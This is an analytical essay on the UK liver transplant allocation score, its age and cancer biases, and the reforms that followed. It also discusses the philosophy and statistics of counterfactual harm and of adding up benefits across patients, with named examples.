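The clearest public account of the UK problem is *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and two other computer and social scientists. They traced the result to the quantity that the score predicts, using earlier medical studies and a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023 rather than new simulations.

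They point out that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so the first half of the formula comes to about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score is then roughly 4.5 minus the years a patient would live without a transplant. It therefore ranks people mostly by need, although its designers adopted it partly to account for survival after the transplant. Age raises a patient's score because older people are more likely to die soon without a transplant. Older people will also have fewer years to benefit from a new liver, but almost all of that disadvantage falls after the five years the formula counts.

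Antony Attia, a co-author of the main medical critiques, and colleagues measured the effect in a 2024 modelling study, using the ages and blood results of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Their main finding was that some older patients not ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe, urgent disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes this finding.

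This is strong evidence about the formula, because anyone who has it can change a patient's age and see how the score changes. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, did something similar. She had learned by accident that a score would decide her priority. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and saw how much her age counted against her. According to Narayanan and colleagues, her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

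Evidence about who receives livers is less direct. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. But younger people can still receive livers that centres allocate themselves. The age discrimination law website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Part of that difference could be because the younger patients were less urgently ill, so it does not isolate the formula's effect.

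NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, gives better evidence of a shift. The median age of adults joining the list for a planned transplant was 55 before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since. Over the same period, there was a statistically significant change in the age mix of patients who received livers from brain-death donors (p = 0.00066). According to the modelling study, the scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients.

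In 2015, a patient group had warned the designers that a five-year cap would understate the life-years younger people stood to gain. It also objected that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, while children and small adults kept some priority. The designers used five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer ones. Narayanan and colleagues think the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be. They note that the developers discussed the cap as a limitation in a 2024 paper but did not mention that it lowers younger patients' priority.

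This kind of error can occur without a profit motive. A public body with no financial stake consulted patients, received an accurate warning and still chose the quantity that was easiest to measure. The manufacturer of the American cost score made a similar choice when it used spending as a proxy for illness. Money may still do harm in the American cases by giving a company a reason to leave an error uncorrected.

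### Patients with cancer

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*Lancet*, 2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the score for a different fault. The formula predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

Suppose Graham has no tumour, and the model predicts that he will live 2.9 of the next five years without a transplant. His doctors then find one. If the prediction rises to 3.6 years, his score falls from 1.7 to 1.0, and he drops down the list because he has become more ill. These figures are invented, but the critics found a change in the same direction.

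According to Narayanan and colleagues, the probable cause is that the developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using data from two different sources. The people in the cancer data may have been younger, or healthier in other ways, so the cancer model could have been right about them on average. The mistake was to compare the two models' predictions as if they described the same kind of patient.

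Both models were ordinary regressions whose coefficients a statistician could inspect. But each model could look sensible by itself, and the fault appeared only when someone ran the same patient's data through both.

For the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022, some months before the *Lancet* letter appeared.

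Four transplant doctors defended the score that summer in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). They argued, according to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first point could justify low priority for some people with cancer, but it can't explain why having a tumour should improve a patient's outlook without treatment.

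### The case for the scheme

The main defence of the scheme is that deaths fell. Allen and colleagues, who include designers of the scheme, found that in its first two years mortality on the waiting list fell, survival from joining the list improved, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Attia's 2024 study also acknowledges that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across the age range. On this evidence, the move towards older patients corrected a real disadvantage as well as creating a new one.

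The longer record is less impressive. The monitoring report gives the share of adults who died on the list or came off it because their condition worsened. The ranges below are for patients who joined the list in different years.

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The best years were clearly better than before, but the worst were about the same. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. This comparison cannot isolate the score's effect, because national offering replaced regional offering on the day the score was introduced, and the pandemic disrupted several of the later years. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any reduction in deaths came from a better assessment of need, national offering, or both.

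NHS Blood and Transplant has less evidence on life-years, the total that the scheme is supposed to increase. Before the launch, researchers simulated allocation by need, utility and benefit, and allocation by benefit did best on life-years for the whole waiting population. But a simulation that measures outcomes over five years would favour a score based on the same period. The monitoring report's summary covers deaths, removals and survival rates, but contains no estimate of the life-years gained.

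Nadia can wait more safely than Graham for another liver, which is a better argument for putting him first than the published figures provide. Without a transplant, he has a 71% chance of dying within five years and she has a 39% chance. Suppose a second suitable liver is certain to arrive in a year, and a transplant then would give either of them as many further years as one now. If Graham gets the first liver and Nadia the second, they can expect about 43.1 years of life between them, compared with 42.6 in the opposite order.

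The result reverses if there is no second liver. Giving the only one to Graham yields 25 years in total, 15 for him and 10 for Nadia, while giving it to Nadia yields 34. So the harm to younger patients depends heavily on whether they later get a transplant. About 70% of people who join the list for a planned liver transplant get one within two years, which supports the defence. But the formula does not reserve the next liver for Nadia. If another patient like Graham joins the list, he will also rank above her, and her score will rise substantially only when she becomes sicker.

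### What has changed since 2022

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score twice. The October 2022 update replaced the estimates used in both survival predictions. In May 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, the organisation stopped hospital inpatient status from affecting the score of patients without cancer. Neither revision removed the five-year limit. In April 2025, the patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 update had helped people with cancer as intended.

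By then a full review was under way. The patient groups asked for it to give more weight to life-years beyond the cap, publish the calculation in a form people could understand, and include quality of life, which a score based only on survival leaves out. Patients described years in which they could not work or sleep, and some reported suicidal thoughts while they waited.

The review's draft went further than repairing the window. PSC Support's *NLOS* response, from September 2025, describes the draft's main recommendations. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties. The reviewers wanted a score based on need, with measures beyond the existing severity formula, possibly including quality of life. They said age should not enter the score as an unadjusted variable. They also proposed extra points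 for groups the score serves badly, an appeals process and a calculator for patients.

These proposals would partly replace the objective instead of measuring it better. If Nadia and Graham had the same blood results, a score without age might rank them equally, which would end her disadvantage but still leave out the extra years she could gain. Narayanan and colleagues dislike removing age because, they argue, a model's fairness often depends more on what it predicts than on its inputs. They suggest collecting longer-term data, or limiting how far recipients' ages may depart from a distribution that society accepts.

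The review committee finished its work by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of its recommendations. Rowe is a leading critic who co-wrote the 2023 *Lancet* critique. Manas gave no starting date for a new score, and there is no public sign that one had replaced the old score by late 2026. PSC Support, citing the draft review, reports an earlier delay, in which changes to the scheme that its advisers had agreed went unimplemented for more than five years.

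### People a correct total would still rank last

The five-year window and the cancer predictions are both proxy gaps, because NHS Blood and Transplant wanted to compare how much longer each patient would live and the score measured something else. Both are design faults, unlike an operational error in September 2019, when for eight days an untested software change altered the number of patients on the offer lists. Designers can reduce both gaps with longer follow-up and models that treat the same patient consistently.

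Suppose the score is repaired so that it exactly measures each person's lifetime gain from a transplant. Nadia's gain is now 20 years and Graham's is 11, so she gets the liver. Graham loses his place even though the data and formula contain no errors, and he can expect to live four years instead of 15. The repair doesn't increase the supply of livers, so helping younger patients this way takes transplants from people like him.

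He may never reach the front. If 12 livers a year match his blood group and size, and 15 people who would each gain more than 11 years join the list annually, someone will always be ahead of him. In a queue he would eventually reach the top, but the benefit ranking on the main list gives no credit for time waited because, as the British Liver Trust explains, research found that doing so did not serve need, utility or benefit.

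Cancer patients could face the same difficulty even after developers fix the implausible predictions. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which used American transplant records, found that people with this cancer lived longer if they had a transplant, but that patients without it were likely to gain more because their livers were failing faster. The researchers described benefit as "indirectly wasted" at the population level when a liver went to someone with cancer. This illustrates the aggregation gap, because the recipient gained years of life and the benefit was wasted only in comparison with the larger gain someone else could have had.

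Maximising life-years does not necessarily favour the sickest people, even when the total is calculated correctly. People who are healthier overall tend to gain the most life-years from a kidney transplant, according to MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* A person with several other illnesses may need an organ urgently and still rank low, because those illnesses will shorten their life after the operation.

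A transplant has been judged the best treatment for everyone on the liver list, but that judgement does not entitle anyone to a particular organ. Whether Graham can reasonably object to losing the organ depends on whether a larger total of life-years can justify his loss, and better statistics cannot settle that question.

The scheme already makes one exception to maximising total life-years. Of the livers that reach its two main lists, it reserves about a tenth for people with variant syndromes, who might otherwise rank too low to receive them. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, the random draw sent 491 of 4,910 livers to the variant-syndrome list, and 209 went to patients on it. The reserve gives these patients a chance that does not depend on outscoring everyone else, but it means fewer offers to people on the other main list.

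## What counts as harm to an individual when the average improves

Repairing the UK liver score would increase the total years of life, but Graham would no longer get his transplant. Whether this harms him depends on what "harm" means. Losing the transplant seems like a harm, but he had no right to that liver, and nobody knows how long he would have lived with it, because his life expectancy with it is an average for patients like him.

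### Three meanings of harm

A person suffers counterfactual harm if they are worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative. They may also be wrongfully denied something they are entitled to. Or a decision may expose them to a higher risk of a bad outcome, whether or not that outcome occurs.

Each of these can happen without the other two. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that, on all the evidence, lowers his risk of dying. The patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction and dies, though he would have recovered without the drug. He is worse off, but he received the care he was entitled to and, as far as anyone could tell, the drug lowered his risk.

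Suppose Joan Pruitt's insurer wrongly ends her coverage on day 17, but her nursing home has a charitable fund that always pays in such cases. She stays until day 26 at no cost. The insurer has denied her coverage that the rules entitle her to, yet she is no worse off and never faced a higher risk.

Finally, suppose the insurer stops a nurse's weekly phone calls to Pruitt, which no rule requires. This raises her chance of a fall in the next year from 10% to 15%, but she doesn't fall and doesn't miss the calls, so only her risk has changed.

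The three kinds of harm usually overlap, but they need different evidence. An auditor can check entitlement by comparing a patient's file with the coverage rules, and appeals records can help bound the number of wrongful denials. Researchers can estimate risk from the records of similar patients, though the estimate depends on which patients they count as similar. Counterfactual harm is the hardest to establish because no one can observe what would have happened to the patient otherwise.

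### Two outcomes, one of them unobservable

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Suppose a hospital replaces its treatment rule. For each patient, let $Y(1)$ be the outcome under the new rule and $Y(0)$ the outcome under the old one, where 1 means alive after a year and 0 means dead. The effect on that patient is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which is 1 if they would survive the year only under the new rule, −1 if they would survive only under the old one, and 0 if the outcome would be the same under both.

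Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If the hospital treats a patient under the new rule and she dies, her record shows that $Y(1) = 0$, but not whether she would have lived under the old rule. The record of a similar patient treated under the old rule shows only that patient's outcome. A randomised trial gives a reliable average for each rule, but it still records only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

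Graham's chance of a liver depends on who else is on the list, but the standard method assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people receive. When goods are scarce, researchers therefore have to compare two complete allocation rules, each applied to everyone.

### How many people an improvement could harm

Although nobody can count the people a new rule harms, the two survival rates limit how many there can be. Every patient belongs to one of four types. Let $a$ be the share who live under either rule, $d$ the share who die under either, $s$ the share who live only under the new rule, and $h$ the share who live only under the old one. Then

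$$P(Y(0)=1) = a + h \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y(1)=1) = a + s.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $h = P(Y(0)=1) - P(Y(1)=1) + s$. Since neither $s$ nor $h$ can be negative, $h$ is at least the fall in survival, if there is one, and otherwise at least zero. The harmed patients would all have lived under the old rule, so $h$ cannot exceed $P(Y(0)=1)$. They all die under the new rule, so it cannot exceed $P(Y(1)=0)$ either. Therefore

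$$\max\{0,\; P(Y(0)=1) - P(Y(1)=1)\} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min\{P(Y(0)=1),\; P(Y(1)=0)\}.$$

Suppose survival rises from 80% to 85%. The share of patients who die but would otherwise have lived could be anywhere from 0% to 15%. The lower bound is zero because survival did not fall. The upper bound is the smaller of the 80% who would have lived before the change and the 15% who die after it. Among 100 patients, the change could save 5 and harm none, or it could save 20 and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived.

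| Type of patient | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live under either rule | 80 | 65 |
| Live only under the new rule | 5 | 20 |
| Live only under the old rule | 0 | 15 |
| Die under either rule | 15 | 0 |

Both columns give 80 survivors under the old rule and 85 under the new one. A trial with a million patients would measure those two rates more precisely but could not show which column is correct. Doctors may have good reason to reject the second column, which assumes that every patient would survive under at least one of the rules, but that reason has to come from medical knowledge rather than the survival rates.

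Hospitals can narrow the range by recording what the old rule would have decided. If both rules give a patient the same care, the switch can't harm that patient, as long as other people's care doesn't affect them. If the rules disagree about only 8 patients in every 100, the number saved and the number harmed can total at most 8. The number saved must also exceed the number harmed by 5, so at most 1.5 patients per 100 are harmed.

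### What patient characteristics add

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls $h$ the "fraction negatively affected" and derives the tightest bounds that data can support when researchers also know patients' characteristics, or covariates. The method applies the bounds to each group of patients with the same characteristics, then averages across groups. If $\mu_0(X)$ and $\mu_1(X)$ are the survival rates under the old and new rules among patients with characteristics $X$, then

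$$E[\max\{0,\; \mu_0(X) - \mu_1(X)\}] \;\le\; h \;\le\; E[\min\{\mu_0(X),\; 1 - \mu_1(X)\}].$$

In each of these two invented hospitals, overall survival rises from 80% to 85%.

| Hospital and group | Share of patients | Survival, old rule | Survival, new rule | Share of group harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, heart disease | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0–10% |
| A, no heart disease | 50% | 90% | 80% | 10–20% |
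| B, critically ill | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0–10% |
| B, all others | 80% | 97.5% | 98.75% | 0–1.25% |

At hospital A, the new rule harms between 5% and 15% of all patients, so some patients must die because of it even though the average improved. At hospital B, it harms at most 3%.

Hospital A can respond by keeping the old rule for patients without heart disease. Survival is then 90% in both groups, and the data no longer prove that anyone is harmed. They don't rule out harm either, because up to 10% of the heart patients might still have done better under the old rule. Kallus shows that this is usual. When every group gets the treatment with the better average, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is always zero, but the upper bound is zero only if, in nearly every group, the outcome of at least one treatment is certain.

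Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share back in work within six months. The data were compatible with nobody losing out until covariates were included, which raised the lower bound on the share harmed above zero. The switch would therefore leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found a job. The method cannot identify those people, only groups that do worse on average, and some members of those groups may still gain.

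### Putting harm into the objective

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes that an algorithm should count harm separately when it chooses an action. In its main example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but with Treatment 1 all the deaths are caused by the disease.

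| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

An algorithm that maximises survival ranks the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer Treatment 1, because the patients who die after receiving it die of the disease and would have died anyway.

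They define the harm of an action $a$ by comparison with a default action $\bar{a}$, here no treatment. If $U$ is the patient's utility, a number for how good the outcome is, the expected harm is

$$h(a) = E[\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}) - U(a)\}].$$

The maximum prevents one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. The algorithm then maximises expected utility minus $\lambda h(a)$, where $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm. With $\lambda = 1$, Treatment 1 scores 80 and Treatment 2 scores 70.

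A trial could not supply the last row of that table, because it would show only that survival rises from 50% to 80% with either treatment. That result is compatible with anything from 0 to 20 patients harmed. The figure of 10 is based on the assumption that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. The method requires a causal model of how each treatment works, and Richens and colleagues assume one in their main results.

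They also applied it to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model fitted to trial data. Giving harm a very high weight ($\lambda = 100$) lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A reduced dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%. That trade-off is attractive if the model correctly predicts how the same patient would respond with and without the drug, but the trials can't confirm this.

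A designer might try to avoid such models by penalising Treatment 2 directly, but Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any fixed objective based only on actions and actual outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions affect outcomes. They do not show that such changes are common.

Other researchers limit harm instead of weighing it against benefit. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, improve average welfare while keeping the worst-case harm, relative to an existing policy, below a chosen limit. In their reanalysis of a breast cancer trial, accounting for harm could change which treatments looked unpromising for which patients. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that keeps the probability of harm below a ceiling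 such as 5%. That probability is an average over patients, so an individual patient's risk may still exceed the ceiling.

### The case against using unobservable outcomes

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this whole approach "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should compare the treatments' recovery rates among patients with the same known characteristics as the one being treated, and choose the treatment with the higher rate. No other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries.

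*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that combining trials with records of ordinary practice can reveal how individuals respond. In its invented trial, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. In ordinary practice, where men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug. Together, the two datasets imply that the drug helps exactly 49% of men and harms exactly 21%. These figures also illustrate the danger of giving harm more weight than benefit. If a doctor treats only when the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm, no man gets the drug, because 49% is less than three times 21%. As a result, 21% of men recover instead of the 49% who would have recovered with the drug.

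Dawid and Senn chose the factor of three, and with a factor of two the men would get the drug. The data give exact figures only because men who don't want the drug never recover with it, and men who want it never recover without it. A doctor who asked each man what he wanted and followed his answer would see 70% recover. Dawid and Senn conclude that finding out more about the patient is better than calculating the probabilities of benefit and harm.

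Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) similarly write in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die". Suppose an improved Treatment 2 cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. For every 100 patients, it would save five more lives than Treatment 1 but harm 7.5 people, so with $\lambda = 1$ it scores 77.5, which is lower than Treatment 1's score.

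Nobody could later check whether those deaths provided the intended protection, because no patient ever learns which type they were. Dawid and Senn doubt that the types exist at all. If chance partly decides whether a patient recovers, there may be no fact about what would have happened under the other treatment.

Sarvet and Stensrud offer an alternative they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. This is close to exposing someone to a higher risk. They argue that this definition fits medical ethics better, since doctors who choose between two treatments with equal average results meet the standard of due care, even if some of their patients would have done better on the other.

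The two definitions disagree less than this suggests. In a 2024 rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud prove that analyses based on the two definitions detect harm in exactly the same cases when they use the same trial and practice data. Kallus's lower bound has the same property, because it rises above zero only when some identifiable group does worse on average. At hospital A, both definitions would lead an investigator to the patients without heart disease. The dispute is about whether a planner should give up expected lives to guard against harm that might exist above the lower bound.

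### Whether harm-averse preferences are consistent

Another objection is that preferences based on counterfactual harm contradict themselves. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for latent tuberculosis.

| Option | Results |
| --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop highly resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
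| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Both resistant forms rank as worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever switching helps at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

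This is a good reason not to compare options two at a time by counting winners and losers. It is a weaker objection to the method of Richens and colleagues, who compare every option with one fixed default. Each option then has a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. A cycle appears only if the baseline changes between comparisons.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2024) gives a simpler objection with two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Anyone forced to choose should take the second. But suppose an objective gives full credit when the first gun spares someone the second would have killed, and half credit when the second spares someone the first would have killed. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the first gun's expected score is 5/42 and the second's is 3/42, so maximizing the objective means choosing the more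 dangerous gun.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) replies by applying the same numbers to bail. Suppose 83% of defendants avoid rearrest if a judge releases them, and 86% if the judge demands cash. Under the same independence assumption, cash bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably choose release, because harm that the state causes seems worse than harm it fails to prevent. The two guns don't differ in this way, so the unequal credit looks absurd there.

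Koch and colleagues also prove that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if each option's description includes what would have happened under the alternatives. The contradictions arise when the description includes only what actually happened. The preferences are therefore consistent under the fuller description, but the outcomes under the alternatives still can't be observed.

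*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. The data can't determine the expected result, so the paper uses bounds. Sarvet and Stensrud object that planners can handle such bounds in several defensible ways, which may lead to different decisions.

The other way is to use only objectives that data can fully evaluate. Koch and colleagues identify these as objectives that add up a separate term for each potential outcome and ignore how a person's potential outcomes are related. With only two options, such an objective always ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary objective based on the decision and its actual outcome. So if an insurer can only pay or refuse, the critics are right in practice, and counterfactuals add nothing that data could settle. With three or more options,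 such as approving, shortening or refusing a stay, counterfactuals can change the ranking.

### How the baseline decides who is harmed by a denial

Counterfactual harm depends on a baseline, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to whoever is asking whether harm occurred. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, and she hasn't harmed him because she had no duty to give him anything. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural baseline is that he receives them, so he is harmed when she doesn't hand them over.

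The same question arises when an insurer refuses coverage. Suppose the insurer stops paying on day 17 for Pruitt, who needs 26 days, and for Walter, an invented patient in the next room. Walter no longer needs skilled care but would like to stay because he is lonely at home. The insurer's previous reviewers allowed everyone 20 days.

| Baseline | Pruitt | Walter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coverage after hospital | Gains 17 days | Gains 17 days |
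| Previous practice | Loses 3 days | Loses 3 days |
| Coverage rules | Loses 9 days | Loses nothing |

Compared with previous practice, the two patients lose the same amount, even though only Pruitt was entitled to stay. If the old reviewers had allowed 15 days, neither would have lost anything by that measure, and an evaluation of the new system would have missed a wrongful denial. The coverage rules are the better baseline for insured care because Pruitt, like Bob, has a claim to something specific. But the missing days harm her health only if she would have recovered better with them.

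Donor livers have no such baseline. Graham can point out that he would have received the liver under the current score, and Nadia can say the same of the repaired one.

Systems with several stages create another difficulty. Suppose a reviewer ends Pruitt's coverage, but an auditor would have ended it the same afternoon if the reviewer had not. Compared with what would have happened without the reviewer's decision, the reviewer made no difference. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so. They measure Alice's direct harm by comparing the robbery with a case in which neither Alice nor Eve robs Bob, because Eve did not actually rob him. The same method would find that the reviewer harmed Pruitt. An investigator could also treat the reviewer and the auditor as one system and compare its decision with the coverage rules.

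Medical researchers often use no treatment as the baseline, which suits a doctor deciding whether to operate but would bias an insurer towards refusing to pay. Suppose an operation raises survival from 80% to 85%, saving 20 patients in every 100 and killing 15 who would otherwise have lived. With $\lambda = 1$, changing the baseline reverses the decision.

| Baseline | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Decision |
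| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No operation | 85 − 15 = 70 | 80 − 0 = 80 | Refuse |
| Operation | 85 − 0 = 85 | 80 − 20 = 60 | Pay |

In the first row, refusing the operation counts as harmless even for the 20 patients who die without it, because a decision that matches the baseline cannot make anyone worse off than the baseline. For the same reason, an insurer that measured harm against no treatment could meet any ceiling on harm by refusing everyone.

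## Whether a larger total can justify one person's loss

A planner and a patient can agree on the baseline and the size of a loss but still disagree about whether other people's gains justify it. Suppose a public insurer has \$100,000 left in this year's budget, and Owen, a 45-year-old patient, has a heart defect that will soon kill him. An operation that costs the full \$100,000 would give him eight more years in good health. The same money would buy physiotherapy for 100 members with painful shoulders, each of whom would gain the equivalent of about five weeks of good health.

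Health economists compare such different benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. They multiply each year of life by a weight for its quality, usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and add up the results. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 congressional study, calculates one such weight by subtracting from 1: 0.257 for a cough or shortness of breath, 0.077 for spending most of the day in a bed or chair, and 0.061 for being unable to do one's main daily activity. A year in that state counts as 0.605 QALYs. On a similar scale, Owen would gain 8 QALYs, and the shoulder patients would gain 0.1 each, or 10 together.

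### The argument for the larger total

The case for treating the shoulders has four premises:

1. The insurer's money is limited, so it cannot spend on other members what it spends on Owen.
2. A QALY counts the same whoever receives it.
3. If the insurer refuses to maximise the total, it leaves someone else worse off.
4. The insurer can add one person's gain to another's.

If all four premises are true, the insurer should treat the shoulders, because 10 is more than 8. Defenders often leave the fourth premise unstated, although most of the philosophical dispute is about it.

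The argument is attractive because it is impartial, so a planner who follows it ignores wealth, fame and connections. The alternative can be much worse. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee chose who would get dialysis, and Das cites an account of how heavily its members relied on their own ideas of social worth.

The premise about money holds for the manager who has to decide this week, though the people who set the budget still have to defend the amount. Refusing to maximise also leaves someone worse off. If the insurer pays for Owen's operation, 100 people will still have painful shoulders. But each of them loses 0.1 QALYs, whereas Owen would lose eight years without it. Every option leaves someone worse off, so that fact alone is no reason to choose one over another.

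The premise about equal QALYs is weaker, because counting QALYs equally is different from counting people equally. Suppose two people will die without treatment and would each live ten more years with it, and one has a permanent disability that the scale rates at 0.6. Treating her yields 6 QALYs, and treating the other person yields 10. A planner who maximizes QALYs and can save only one will choose the person without the disability, although both want to live and the treatment works equally well for both.

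Some philosophers also think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?* (1991). If his benefit gets double weight, Owen's 8 QALYs count as 16 and he gets the operation. Any weight above 1.25 would have the same effect, and nobody has a convincing way to choose the number. The insurer would also still be adding up benefits, so if it could treat 161 shoulders for the same money, their total would be 16.1 and Owen would again miss out on the operation.

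### Adding up the gains of different people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to weighing one person's losses against other people's gains by adding them together. One person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person feels the pain and enjoys the health. Rawls thought utilitarians, who judge institutions by total or average welfare, apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person, even though someone who bears a loss may get none of the benefit. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

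I find this persuasive as a reason to doubt that the sum settles the question, but it doesn't establish whom the insurer should treat, because the shoulder patients are separate persons too. Rawls designed his own principles for a society's basic institutions and said little about how to divide a medical budget.

In the main case of *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines that one man needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, just as many people's mild headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and a coin toss gives each the same chance of surviving.

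Taurek would also toss a coin between one person and a million, which most people find impossible to accept. He allowed, though, that a public rescue service might have to save the larger group if the citizens had paid for it together and each would have agreed to that policy beforehand. A public insurer looks much more like that rescue service than like a private owner of a drug, so Taurek's argument supports Owen less than it first seems.

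T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. A person's grounds for rejecting it depend on what it would do to that person, so complaints are compared one person at a time. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, trapped in a television transmitter and receiving painful shocks while a huge audience watches a World Cup match. Engineers can free Jones only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

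In the insurer's case, the method compares Owen's eight years with one shoulder patient's 0.1 QALYs. His complaint is 80 times as large, and the other 99 patients do not change the comparison. Scanlon does let the number of people break a tie. If two people on one side and one on the other all face death, the second person on the larger side is enough reason to save the two.

Alastair Norcross replied to such views in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with the example of speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one for convenience. If that is reasonable, many small benefits can apparently outweigh some deaths. But each driver also gains from the higher limit and bears only a small risk, whereas Owen knows he is the one who will die.

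### Claims too small to count

Pure one-to-one comparison also has bad results. It would save one person from losing eight years rather than save a thousand people from losing seven each. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise, known as limited aggregation, in which a planner adds up claims but leaves out any that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim.

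Under Voorhoeve's test, whether a smaller claim counts against a larger one depends on what a person could permissibly do for themselves. Someone may refuse to sacrifice both legs to save a stranger's life, so a threat to a person's legs can count against a threat to another's life. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mildly sore shoulder, so the shoulder patients' claims are irrelevant beside Owen's, and even a million of them would not change the decision. If the money could instead give five people 2 QALYs each, their claims would probably count, and their total of 10 would outweigh his 8.

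The compromise makes decisions less consistent. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as large as the largest competing claim.

| Option | People treated | QALYs each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| D | 150 | 0.1 | 15 |

When the insurer compares the options in pairs, B beats A, C beats B, and D beats C. But A beats D, because 0.1 is far less than a fifth of 8. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on what else is available. With all four options open, only the claims in A and B count, and the insurer chooses B. If the patient in A then dies of something else, the insurer chooses C instead, although nothing has happened to the patients in B or C.

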